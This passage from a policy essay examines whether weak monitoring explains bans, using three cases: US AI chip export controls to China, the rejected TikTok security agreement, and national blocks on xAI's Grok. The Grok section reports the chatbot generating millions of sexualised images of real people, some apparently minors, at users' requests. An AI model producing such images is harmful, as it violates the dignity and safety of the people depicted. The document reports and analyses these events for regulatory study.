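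A third case, Megaspeed in Singapore, involves Nvidia chips and is still under investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China.

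Prosecutions cannot establish the detection rate, because nobody knows how many smuggled shipments went unnoticed. They show that the ban on sales to China was far from costless to enforce, unlike the ban in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. It raised the price of chips and reduced the supply, as drug bans do, and it made smuggling profitable.

### The conditions of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The new performance limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold of 4,800. Stronger chips and shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of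 denial.

An exporter has to meet a list of conditions before officials will consider an application on its merits. Some of these conditions can be checked much more thoroughly than others.

| Condition | What the Bureau receives | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip performs as described | A certificate from an independent US laboratory | Tests on a sample from each batch |
| Exports to China stay within 50 percent of US sales | The exporter's shipment figures | Sales and customs records |
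| American customers face no delay | The exporter's certification, with supporting data | Order books, in part |
| No military or weapons use | The exporter's confirmation | Inspection in China |
| The buyer screens its customers | The buyer's description of its procedures | Inspection of the buyer's records |
| The buyer discloses remote users | A list, obtained from the buyer | The data centre's access logs |
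| Models trained on the chips stay with disclosed users | The exporter's assurance, resting on the buyer's | Probably nothing short of continuous access to the buyer's systems |

The laboratory test is verification in the strict sense. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It chooses which chips to sample and confirms that their processing performance, memory and data-exchange speeds are no higher than the application states. The test would catch an exporter who secretly shipped an improved version, but it provides no information about the buyer.

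The volume cap is also fairly easy to verify. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers for use in the United States, it could export no more than half a million in total to China and Macau. The rule measures volume by processing performance, but for a single chip model this is equivalent to counting chips. The cap is calculated from the product's first American sale, so a chip that had sold well in the United States for years had a large export allowance from the start. The Bureau still has to check that chips recorded as American sales stayed in the country.

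The supply condition is harder to check. Besides avoiding delays to American orders, the exporter has to certify that chip factories will not divert capacity from American customers to make chips for China. An order book can show late deliveries, but deciding whether capacity was diverted requires a judgement about what the factory would otherwise have produced.

To check the end-use conditions, the Bureau relies on statements from the buyer and the exporter, who both want the sale to go through. The buyer tells the exporter how it screens its customers and which ones will use the chips over the internet, and the exporter passes this on to the Bureau. The list of remote users must include those located in, or controlled from, China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify, "through the ultimate consignee,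 if necessary", that the buyer will not give models trained on the chips to undisclosed users, a transfer that customs officers would not see.

The Bureau promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not specify any. It provides for no new inspectors, no right to enter a Chinese data centre and no duty to hand over access logs. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take applicants 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. Official paperwork estimates tend to be perfunctory, but 17 minutes is too little time to investigate a cloud company's customers.

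The end-use conditions give a large exporter a reason to question a buyer whose story sounds wrong, because an exporter who submits a false certification risks prosecution and the loss of future licences. The strength of this incentive depends on the chance of getting caught, which is presumably low for conduct inside a Chinese data centre.

Permitting sales may also have made smuggling harder to prove. When nearly all sales were illegal, an H200 in a Shenzhen data centre was good evidence that someone had broken the law. Once licensed H200s can be there too, an investigator needs serial numbers and sales records to tell a smuggled chip from a licensed one. Glaeser and Shleifer's untaxed bottles of liquor pose the same problem.

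### Why the policy changed

Trade policy explains the January rule better than any improvement in monitoring. President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and the change followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government also stood to earn money from a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, when they enter the United States on their way to China. They have to take this route because the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and a laboratory tests them there before they are sent on.

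Events inside the Bureau suggest the same conclusion. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. There is no sign that officials had just found a reliable way to check end use, which could also have explained the speed.

A defender of the rule could argue that end use matters less than it did in 2022. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the rule keeps out of China. The performance ceiling and the volume cap limit how much American computing power China can buy, whoever uses it. If the government could tolerate even the Chinese military having that much, it would not need to know who the users were. This would be a sensible policy, and it comes close to permitting only what a regulator can verify, because officials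 can check the limits that matter most.

However, the Bureau did not defend the rule this way. It presented the ban on military use and the screening of remote users as protections for national security, and published no estimate of the harm if buyers ignored them. A cap at half of American sales is also high for a policy that relies on scarcity. The limits on performance and volume probably made the decision easier to defend, but do not seem to have prompted it.

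The US banned nearly all sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and began to allow them in January 2026. US officials could see little of what happened inside Chinese data centres in 2022 and only slightly more in 2026, so weak monitoring cannot explain both decisions. It probably contributed to the ban, though the administration at the time already wanted to restrict China. It did not stop a later administration that wanted to sell the chips.

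Ten months later the government tightened the rules again, and this time monitoring was part of the official explanation. A Chinese company can rent a chip in a data centre abroad instead of importing one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies getting around the export controls through such rentals.

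Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among data centres that run as a single system. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

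The threshold is precise, but the exporter's duty depends on what it knows, and a Chinese customer can rent through a subsidiary or reseller, just as the military once bought Xeons through shell companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This part of the rule fits the descriptive claim better. The Bureau could not tell honest buyers in those five countries from smugglers, so it required licences for all of them except the group it found easiest to trust. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, however, and officials may grant most applications.

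### What a location check can prove

The proposals to improve monitoring focus on locating chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, or "ping", and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. In practice the distance is shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

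A quick reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one may mean a distant chip or just a congested network. If no reply comes, the chip may be in China, broken or in storage, and someone has to check in person.

The server must also verify that the right chip replied. Newer chips can sign their replies with a secret key, a process called attestation. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H200, the main chip that the January rule allows into China. Voltgrid also relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location, and an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish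 Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Even a perfect location check would not identify a chip's user. A company in Beijing could remotely use a chip that stays in Kuala Lumpur and passes every check. There is little doubt about the location of H200s lawfully imported into China, but it is unclear whether the military has access to them. Checking what a cluster of chips is computing would require different tools, which researchers have proposed mainly for enforcing limits on AI training.

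Location checks are most useful for enforcing a ban on shipping chips to a country, and they would have helped against the smuggling that followed the 2022 rule. They can do little to enforce conditions on how chips are used there, such as the end-use conditions of 2026.

Nvidia introduced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications to infer whether chips are where they should be. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips. These providers can use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau audits them. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Voltgrid points out that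 Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to a customer that refused. Nvidia says it also visits customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

### Sales and legislation in late 2026

Few H200s reached mainland China in the first months of the new policy. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though Washington had licensed more buyers. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, after China issued import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States was thought to allow each company as many as 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

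Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its executive Colette Kress told investors that shipments had stopped and that the company had no plans for more, but she gave no reason. AsiaOne also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports.

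American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there have presumably already met the US export conditions. The Chinese government was mainly responsible for keeping them out of mainland data centres, so there is little evidence on how well the US conditions work. If no H200 turns up in a Chinese military laboratory over the next year, the screening of buyers may have had little to do with it.

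Congress is close to requiring the tracking that the January rule left out. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Faisal explains that it would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking where exported AI chips go or for monitoring inventories of them. A draft allowed for facility inspections, company statements or location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice of method matters because a signed ping provides evidence, while a company's statement would only be another promise.

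The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia had told him privately that it could do the tracking. Nvidia did not put this in writing, but its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

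On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had yet voted on the package.

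One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Supporters of the bills want both more monitoring and a stricter ban. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, opposes sending any chips to China and said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". She sees tracking as a way to enforce the ban. If the ban were only a substitute for monitoring, better tracking would be a reason to relax it.

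## TikTok's rejected monitoring agreement

American officials could see little of what Chinese buyers did with AI chips, but TikTok offered to let outsiders inspect its software. Officials rejected the offer, and in 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose the American market. If weak monitoring explains that decision, the inspections TikTok offered must not have let officials check something that mattered to them.

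TikTok shows short videos to about 170 million Americans a month. Its recommendation algorithm selects candidate videos for each user and ranks them using machine-learning models that predict which will appeal most. ByteDance wrote the algorithm, and its engineers, some of them in China, keep changing it. U.S. officials feared that the Chinese government would use its legal power over ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, or would secretly influence which videos Americans saw. *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the law, describes these fears and the negotiations over them.

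### The 2022 offer

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agency heads that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, began questioning ByteDance in 2019. President Trump ordered a sale in August 2020, and TikTok sued. The court paused the case in 2021 while the company negotiated with the Biden administration. TikTok submitted its last draft of a National Security Agreement in August 2022.

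The draft gave responsibility for American users' data to a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, whose senior managers would need the government's approval. The draft's definitions, in the *Joint Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court, divided the data into three classes. One class, "Protected Data", covered almost everything TikTok collects about a person, including typing rhythms and how long they watch each video. This data generally stayed protected even after being anonymised or aggregated, and ByteDance could see it only under limited-access protocols.

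TikTok could send ByteDance the other two classes. "Public Data" meant posted videos, comments and similar material. "Excepted Data" included engineering and business metrics, data that kept the American app working with the global one, and records of purchases made through the app. After a year, only the subsidiary could keep the purchase records, with some exceptions.

Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and review the source code. ByteDance would set up inspection centres in approved countries where Oracle, the subsidiary and other outsiders could read the code, and Oracle would have 180 days for its first review. The government could order a temporary shutdown if TikTok ran code that nobody had reviewed or broke the rules on Protected Data. TikTok called this power a "kill switch", and one of its witnesses said that no agreement of this kind had included such a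 strong remedy before.

### Why officials refused

The government said it lacked the visibility and resources to monitor whether TikTok kept its promises, and so could not deter TikTok from breaking them. It also did not trust ByteDance or the new subsidiary to comply in good faith. Forbes had reported that ByteDance employees misused American users' data even after TikTok set up the subsidiary.

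However, the agreement itself allowed some American data to go to China and let ByteDance executives keep directing TikTok's American business. A senior official who took part in the talks described this as the most fundamental problem. Better monitoring would therefore have answered only some of the government's objections.

| Part of the offer | The government's objection | Would better monitoring have answered it? |
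|---|---|---|
| Oracle reviews the source code | The review would be inadequate, and China could exert influence in ways that no code review would reveal | Only the first part |
| Limits on sending data to ByteDance | Some data would still go to China, with the agreement's permission | No |
| Anonymised data | Someone could get around the anonymisation | Partly |
| A separate subsidiary | Its staff would give in to pressure from ByteDance | Partly, if outsiders could detect the pressure |
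| Temporary shutdown | The government could use it only on limited grounds, and might not see a violation | Only the second part |

The government argued that even "assuming every line of Source Code could be monitored and verified", China could still exert influence through the platform's commercial features. The court did not name these features, but one may be "heating", TikTok's term for promoting particular videos to serve commercial or other goals. A reviewer could confirm that the heating software works as described without learning why an employee chose to promote a video. TikTok replied that the American subsidiary approved such choices, but this approval is a safeguard only if the subsidiary is independent.

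Perfect verification would therefore have shown only that TikTok was following terms that officials considered too loose. This counts against the monitoring explanation, but not decisively. Distrust is partly a monitoring problem, because an official who could see everything ByteDance did would have less need to trust it.

The two sides could have written a stricter agreement, with no data flows and no direction from ByteDance. But TikTok said it could not compete with global rivals if it had to stop sharing data with the rest of its platform, and such an agreement would have been close to a sale anyway. Weak monitoring was one reason officials refused the 2022 draft, but they would probably have refused it even if they could have monitored every promise.

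### A sale or a ban

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law in April 2024. From 19 January 2025 it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok unless the president found that a "qualified divestiture" had taken place. The divestiture had to end foreign adversary control of the app and rule out any "operational relationship" between TikTok's American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

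The government can easily check whether an app store offers TikTok, much as Glaeser and Shleifer's inspector could see whether a liquor shop was open on Sunday. Checking that engineers at two companies have stopped working together is much harder. The law made the ban simple to enforce, but the government would still need to monitor any sale that lifted it.

The law also covered ByteDance's other apps. Its challengers objected that it could apply to CapCut, a video editor that they said collected no user data and gave China nothing to manipulate. The D.C. Circuit answered that the government's concerns about ByteDance justified covering the whole company, and that the challengers had not shown CapCut to be harmless.

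### How the courts treated monitoring

TikTok argued that the First Amendment required the government to accept the 2022 agreement as a less restrictive alternative to a forced sale. The D.C. Circuit assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied. Under that test, the agreement had to serve the government's goals as well as a forced sale would, or almost as well.

TikTok's witness said that standard industry methods would speed up Oracle's review. The government did not dispute this, but after long technical discussions with Oracle it doubted that the review would be good enough. The judges called this a disagreement of judgement rather than fact and deferred to the government, saying they could "neither fault nor second guess" its position on visibility and trust.

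A group of TikTok users proposed a narrower rule that would stop the app from collecting location and contact data. The court replied that the government was worried about more than those two kinds of data, and that limiting particular data would in any case be less effective than a sale because the government could not monitor TikTok. This second reason is the ruling's most direct support for the monitoring explanation.

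The court relied on its own 2023 ruling in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC*. In that case, the Federal Communications Commission had revoked the authorisations that let certain companies under Chinese government control operate communication lines in the United States. The court upheld the revocation because the companies had proved untrustworthy, which made any agreement with them too risky. The government could not "comprehensively monitor compliance" or reliably detect state-sponsored evasion. By this reasoning, a regulator needs more monitoring capacity when a foreign government may be helping to hide violations.

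TikTok complained that Congress had never properly considered its offer and had made no findings to explain the law. The court answered that Congress did not have to make findings. Officials had briefed congressional committees during the negotiations, and TikTok had lobbied members and urged its users to call them. This shows that Congress knew about the offer, but not that it compared it carefully with the law. The executive branch had examined the offer much more closely, in dozens of meetings over more than two years. Because the judges deferred to the government's judgment, they did not test whether it could have built the monitoring capacity it said it lacked.

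They also saw a danger in involving officials in the daily operations of a major communications platform, as the agreement would have done, because this could itself raise First Amendment problems. A regulator of toys or chips can hire more inspectors without this difficulty.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying on the danger to Americans' data. It called the law a "conditional ban" that would last until a sale ended China's control (quoted in Ballou, 2026, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*). The condition concerned who controlled the app, which is easier to establish, using share registers and contracts, than how the app treats its users' data.

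### The joint venture

TikTok shut down in the United States on 18 January 2025 and came back within hours, after Trump, then president-elect, promised an extension. He then repeatedly suspended enforcement for a year, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a deal was well advanced (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*). Anyone with a phone could see that the app was still available, but a ban that is easy to monitor does little if the government does not want to enforce it.

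The sale closed on 22 January 2026. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15 percent each, ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, and other investors own the rest. Most of the seven board members are American, and the chief executive of TikTok's global business also has a seat. The global business's American companies still run e-commerce, advertising and marketing.

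The joint venture must retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. It is less certain who owns the underlying algorithm. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) found the announcement unclear on this point, while Ballou's filing states that ByteDance owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture.

Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement looked a lot like ByteDance's proposal from years earlier. Oracle still stores the data and helps review the source code, and the venture grew out of the subsidiary TikTok created to protect American data. The main differences are that American investors now hold most of the shares and Oracle is an owner with a board seat.

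Because Oracle is a part-owner, its review is not a third-party audit. Its stake might make it more careful, since a scandal would reduce the stake's value, but it also gives Oracle a reason to keep quiet about a fault that could take the app off the market. The venture has hired outside cybersecurity experts to audit its privacy and security programme. The standards it names cover data and system security, so an auditor could certify full compliance without finding out whether the algorithm favours videos that suit the Chinese government.

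*Executive Order 14352* (Trump, 2025) promised "intense monitoring" of software updates, algorithms and data flows by "trusted security partners". The attorney general receives their information and may take further steps to verify compliance. The order did not create an inspection team, require the partners to be independent of the owners, or mention the temporary shutdown power that TikTok had offered in 2022.

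A 2022 law banned TikTok from federal devices. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban no longer applied, partly because the joint venture controlled the data and kept ByteDance staff from accessing it directly. In August, Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, told agencies that employees could use TikTok on government devices. The change of ownership gave officials some reason to trust the company more than they had trusted ByteDance, but the Office of Legal Counsel still relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel for its account of the safeguards.

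Two investors in TikTok's rivals and a former employee have asked a court to order the government to investigate the deal. In Ballou's filing, they allege that the venture and ByteDance still share software and staff, and that ByteDance employees receive aggregated data about American users. The three have money at stake, and no court has ruled on their allegations. If the data allegation is true, the present arrangement may be looser than the 2022 draft, which generally protected aggregated data too. But the draft's exceptions for business metrics and purchase records might have allowed some of the same transfers.

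The government asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the petitioners had filed too late and that the investors lacked standing (the legal right to sue), according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). Neither argument concerns whether ByteDance still has access. On 20 July the court referred the government's request to a panel of judges, and on 24 July Vamshidhar and Ligon (2026), in *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, listed the case as ongoing.

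The sale moved much of the monitoring to a company that American investors control, and Oracle still does a large part of it. The sale may have reduced the Chinese government's influence enough to justify lighter supervision, but there is little public evidence that federal officials can see more of TikTok's algorithm than they could when they rejected the 2022 offer.

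## Grok's sexualised images and the national blocks of January 2026

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results as public replies. Three Southeast Asian governments had blocked Grok by the middle of January. The images were easy to find, unlike the software at issue in TikTok's dispute with the US government, which outsiders could not see. Weak monitoring could therefore explain the blocks only if officials were unable to check Grok's safeguards.

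### Counting the images

Researchers had figures on the images within days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, covers more than 20,000 images. About 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model.

The most widely quoted estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the nonprofit took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. It classed 65 percent of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million images overall, and estimated that 23,000 showed children. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively and found at least 1.8 million sexualised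 images of women.

The estimate for children rests on about 100 sampled images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, before allowing for mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the Center was estimating sexualised images, which are not all illegal. *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* (Particle.news) points out that the Center also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. These doubts make the size of the problem uncertain but give little reason to doubt that it existed.

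### From notices to blocks

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the country's internet regulator, first tried to negotiate, sending notices to X Corp on 3 January and xAI on 8 January (Yusof, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*, 2026). The regulator demanded effective technical protections, but X's replies of 7 and 9 January dealt only with ways for users to report images (Newswav, *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok*, 2026). When removal depends on user reports, a victim has to find the image before anyone removes it.

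Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day (Fortune, 2026). The Philippines followed a few days later. All three governments restricted the whole chatbot, including its use for homework and recipes, because it could produce sexualised images.

Indonesia and Malaysia both objected to Grok's lack of effective safeguards, and neither complained that it could not tell whether Grok was safe. An Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents (Michigan Public, 2026). Malaysia's regulator judged X's replies inadequate. It promised to keep the block until effective safeguards were in place (Bernama, 2026). Both governments seem to have used the block to pressure a foreign company that was not doing what they asked.

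### How a national block works

Governments usually block a website by ordering internet providers to cut off access. When someone types a website's name, the provider's servers look up the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. In the simplest block, the provider refuses to look up the banned name or sends the user to a government notice. In a stricter block, the provider also discards traffic to the banned addresses.

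Users can get round a simple block in a minute or two by switching their phone to a foreign lookup service. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer in another country, also gets round most stricter blocks. Officials can easily check that a provider has obeyed the order but would struggle to count the people avoiding the block.

Grok posed a further difficulty because it was also built into X. Connections to X are encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer is using X but not whether they are using Grok. Blocking Grok's own website and app therefore leaves the version inside X working unless the government also blocks X, which neither Indonesia nor Malaysia did. Most of the known images had spread through X, where Grok's account kept answering Malaysian users after the block began.

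Only xAI and X could close that channel, by changing what Grok would do for users in a given country. The blocks were therefore a weak barrier but more useful as a threat, because a company that wants to do business in a country of more than 280 million people has a reason to settle.

### Restoring access on a written promise

X restricted the feature on 14 January. According to Particle.news, the January measures limited image tools to paying users, barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked the feature where it was illegal. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still digitally undress people.

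Malaysia lifted its block later that month. The regulator had earlier said it would deal with the companies subject to "demonstrable compliance" with Malaysian law. According to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, X then confirmed at a meeting that it had introduced the necessary measures. The regulator restored access after considering these "initial confirmations", but monitoring was to continue. The Philippines had also restored access by then, after xAI promised changes.

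Indonesia announced on 1 February that it was restoring Grok "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision" (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). According to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026), X had sent a letter describing stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and enforcement, and procedures for handling incidents. The ministry said it would verify these measures and keep testing them (VOI, *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*). Sabar called the letter a basis for evaluation (Antara News, *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*).

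The ministry could test the first two promises without X's help. Each week, an official in Jakarta could upload photographs of consenting colleagues and ask Grok in several languages to undress them. If Grok produced the images, that would be clear evidence of a breach, though refusals would not prove that no wording works. Checking the other two promises depends largely on X's records. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which testing the chatbot could not have revealed.

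Both governments restored the service on the basis of a written promise from the company and left the checking for later. It is unclear whether Indonesia has published any test results since, so the public cannot easily tell whether the supervision was strict.

This is evidence against weak monitoring as the main cause of the blocks. If officials had blocked Grok because they could not check it, one would expect them to restore it once they could. But the changes in January were in X's behaviour and its willingness to make promises. Officials may have tested Grok privately before lifting the blocks, which would make their decisions look more careful, but they did not cite such tests as the reason.

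### Investigations in Britain, the EU and California

Other governments responded to the images by opening investigations, without blocking Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X in January under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the European Commission also opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

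| Place | First response | Who could order a block | Pornography made by consenting adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Block | The communications ministry | Illegal |
| Malaysia | Notices, then a block | The communications regulator | Illegal |
| Britain | Investigation | A court, if Ofcom asks | Legal |
| European Union | Investigation | A national court, as a last resort | Generally legal |
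| California | Investigation | A court at most, with serious First Amendment obstacles | Legal |

Legal powers probably explain most of the difference. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, described the British procedure to a parliamentary committee in October. Griffiths (2026) wrote in *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom can ask a court for a block only while a service is still breaking its duties. An interim order is supposed to be quicker, but in practice it needs a similar level of evidence. Griffiths acknowledged that a court-led process does not allow "particularly speedy action". Ofcom had barely begun its investigation when X restricted the feature on 14 January. To get a block after that, it would have had to show that the breach was continuing.

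In Indonesia, by contrast, blocking is a routine administrative tool. The communications ministry blocked TikTok for about a week in 2018 over pornographic and other content, and restored access when the company promised to remove the material. Indonesia's block on Grok followed much the same course.

Pornography law made the blocks easier to justify. Fortune notes that Indonesia and Malaysia both have strict rules against online pornography, so officials there did not need to establish who had consented. British and Californian investigators, by contrast, have to separate unlawful images from lawful ones. But strict laws and blocking powers do not always lead to a block. India restricts obscene material and has often blocked pornographic sites, yet it left Grok online and, according to The New York Times, started an investigation.

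Inspection capacity is harder to separate from the other two. Ofcom and the European Commission can demand internal documents and have specialist staff to read them, and California can pursue a company with offices in the state. Indonesia and Malaysia had much less power over xAI, but they controlled their own internet providers. A regulator that can compel answers has less need to block a service to get them. This reasonably supports the monitoring explanation, though it has more to do with power over the company than with an inability to see what Grok was doing.

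The investigations were also slow. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its case in October (Ofcom, 2026), and Vergnolle described the European investigation as undecided on 3 December. The blocks lasted no more than about three weeks. It is impossible to say whether the blocks did more than the investigations to change Grok, because X was facing all of this pressure at once.

### What the EU's monitoring missed

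The European case raises doubts about whether a large regulatory apparatus guarantees good monitoring. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services every year. X had published three reports on these assessments, and none mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate.

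The Commission had legal access, staff and regular reports, whose contents X decided. Independent researchers might have provided evidence that X had not selected, but Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked the group's work on sexualised images. Marsh also points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on the platform went well beyond Grok.

### The European ban on nudification

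On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI systems that undress people, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include one. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, states that the member states' governments added a ban in March 2026 and that Parliament adopted an equivalent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

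The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer (an organisation or professional who uses the system) is liable only for using it to make the banned material. Private individuals acting for personal reasons fall mainly under criminal law.

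The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The ban would not cover many of the January images that prompted it. Those images put adults in bikinis or underwear, and the ban excludes pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. The law also allows medical imaging, applications that let people try on clothes, and explicit material whose subject has consented. Suppliers that rely on consent need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate it.

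Inspectors can tell from a product's advertising that it is sold for undressing people. They would have to test general image generators, though, which are banned only under certain conditions, and those conditions are not yet very clear. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

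The EU had a simpler reason than weak monitoring to ban products made to undress people without their consent, which is that they have almost no legitimate use. Suppose the harmless uses in the earlier hypothetical example were worth nothing, with potential harm still at 120 and monitoring at 10. Allowing the product under conditions that stop half the harm yields −70, while a ban that stops half the harm yields −60. Conditional permission is better only if it stops at least 8 percentage points more of the harm than the ban does. Even a regulator with excellent monitoring would therefore have little reason to permit the product.

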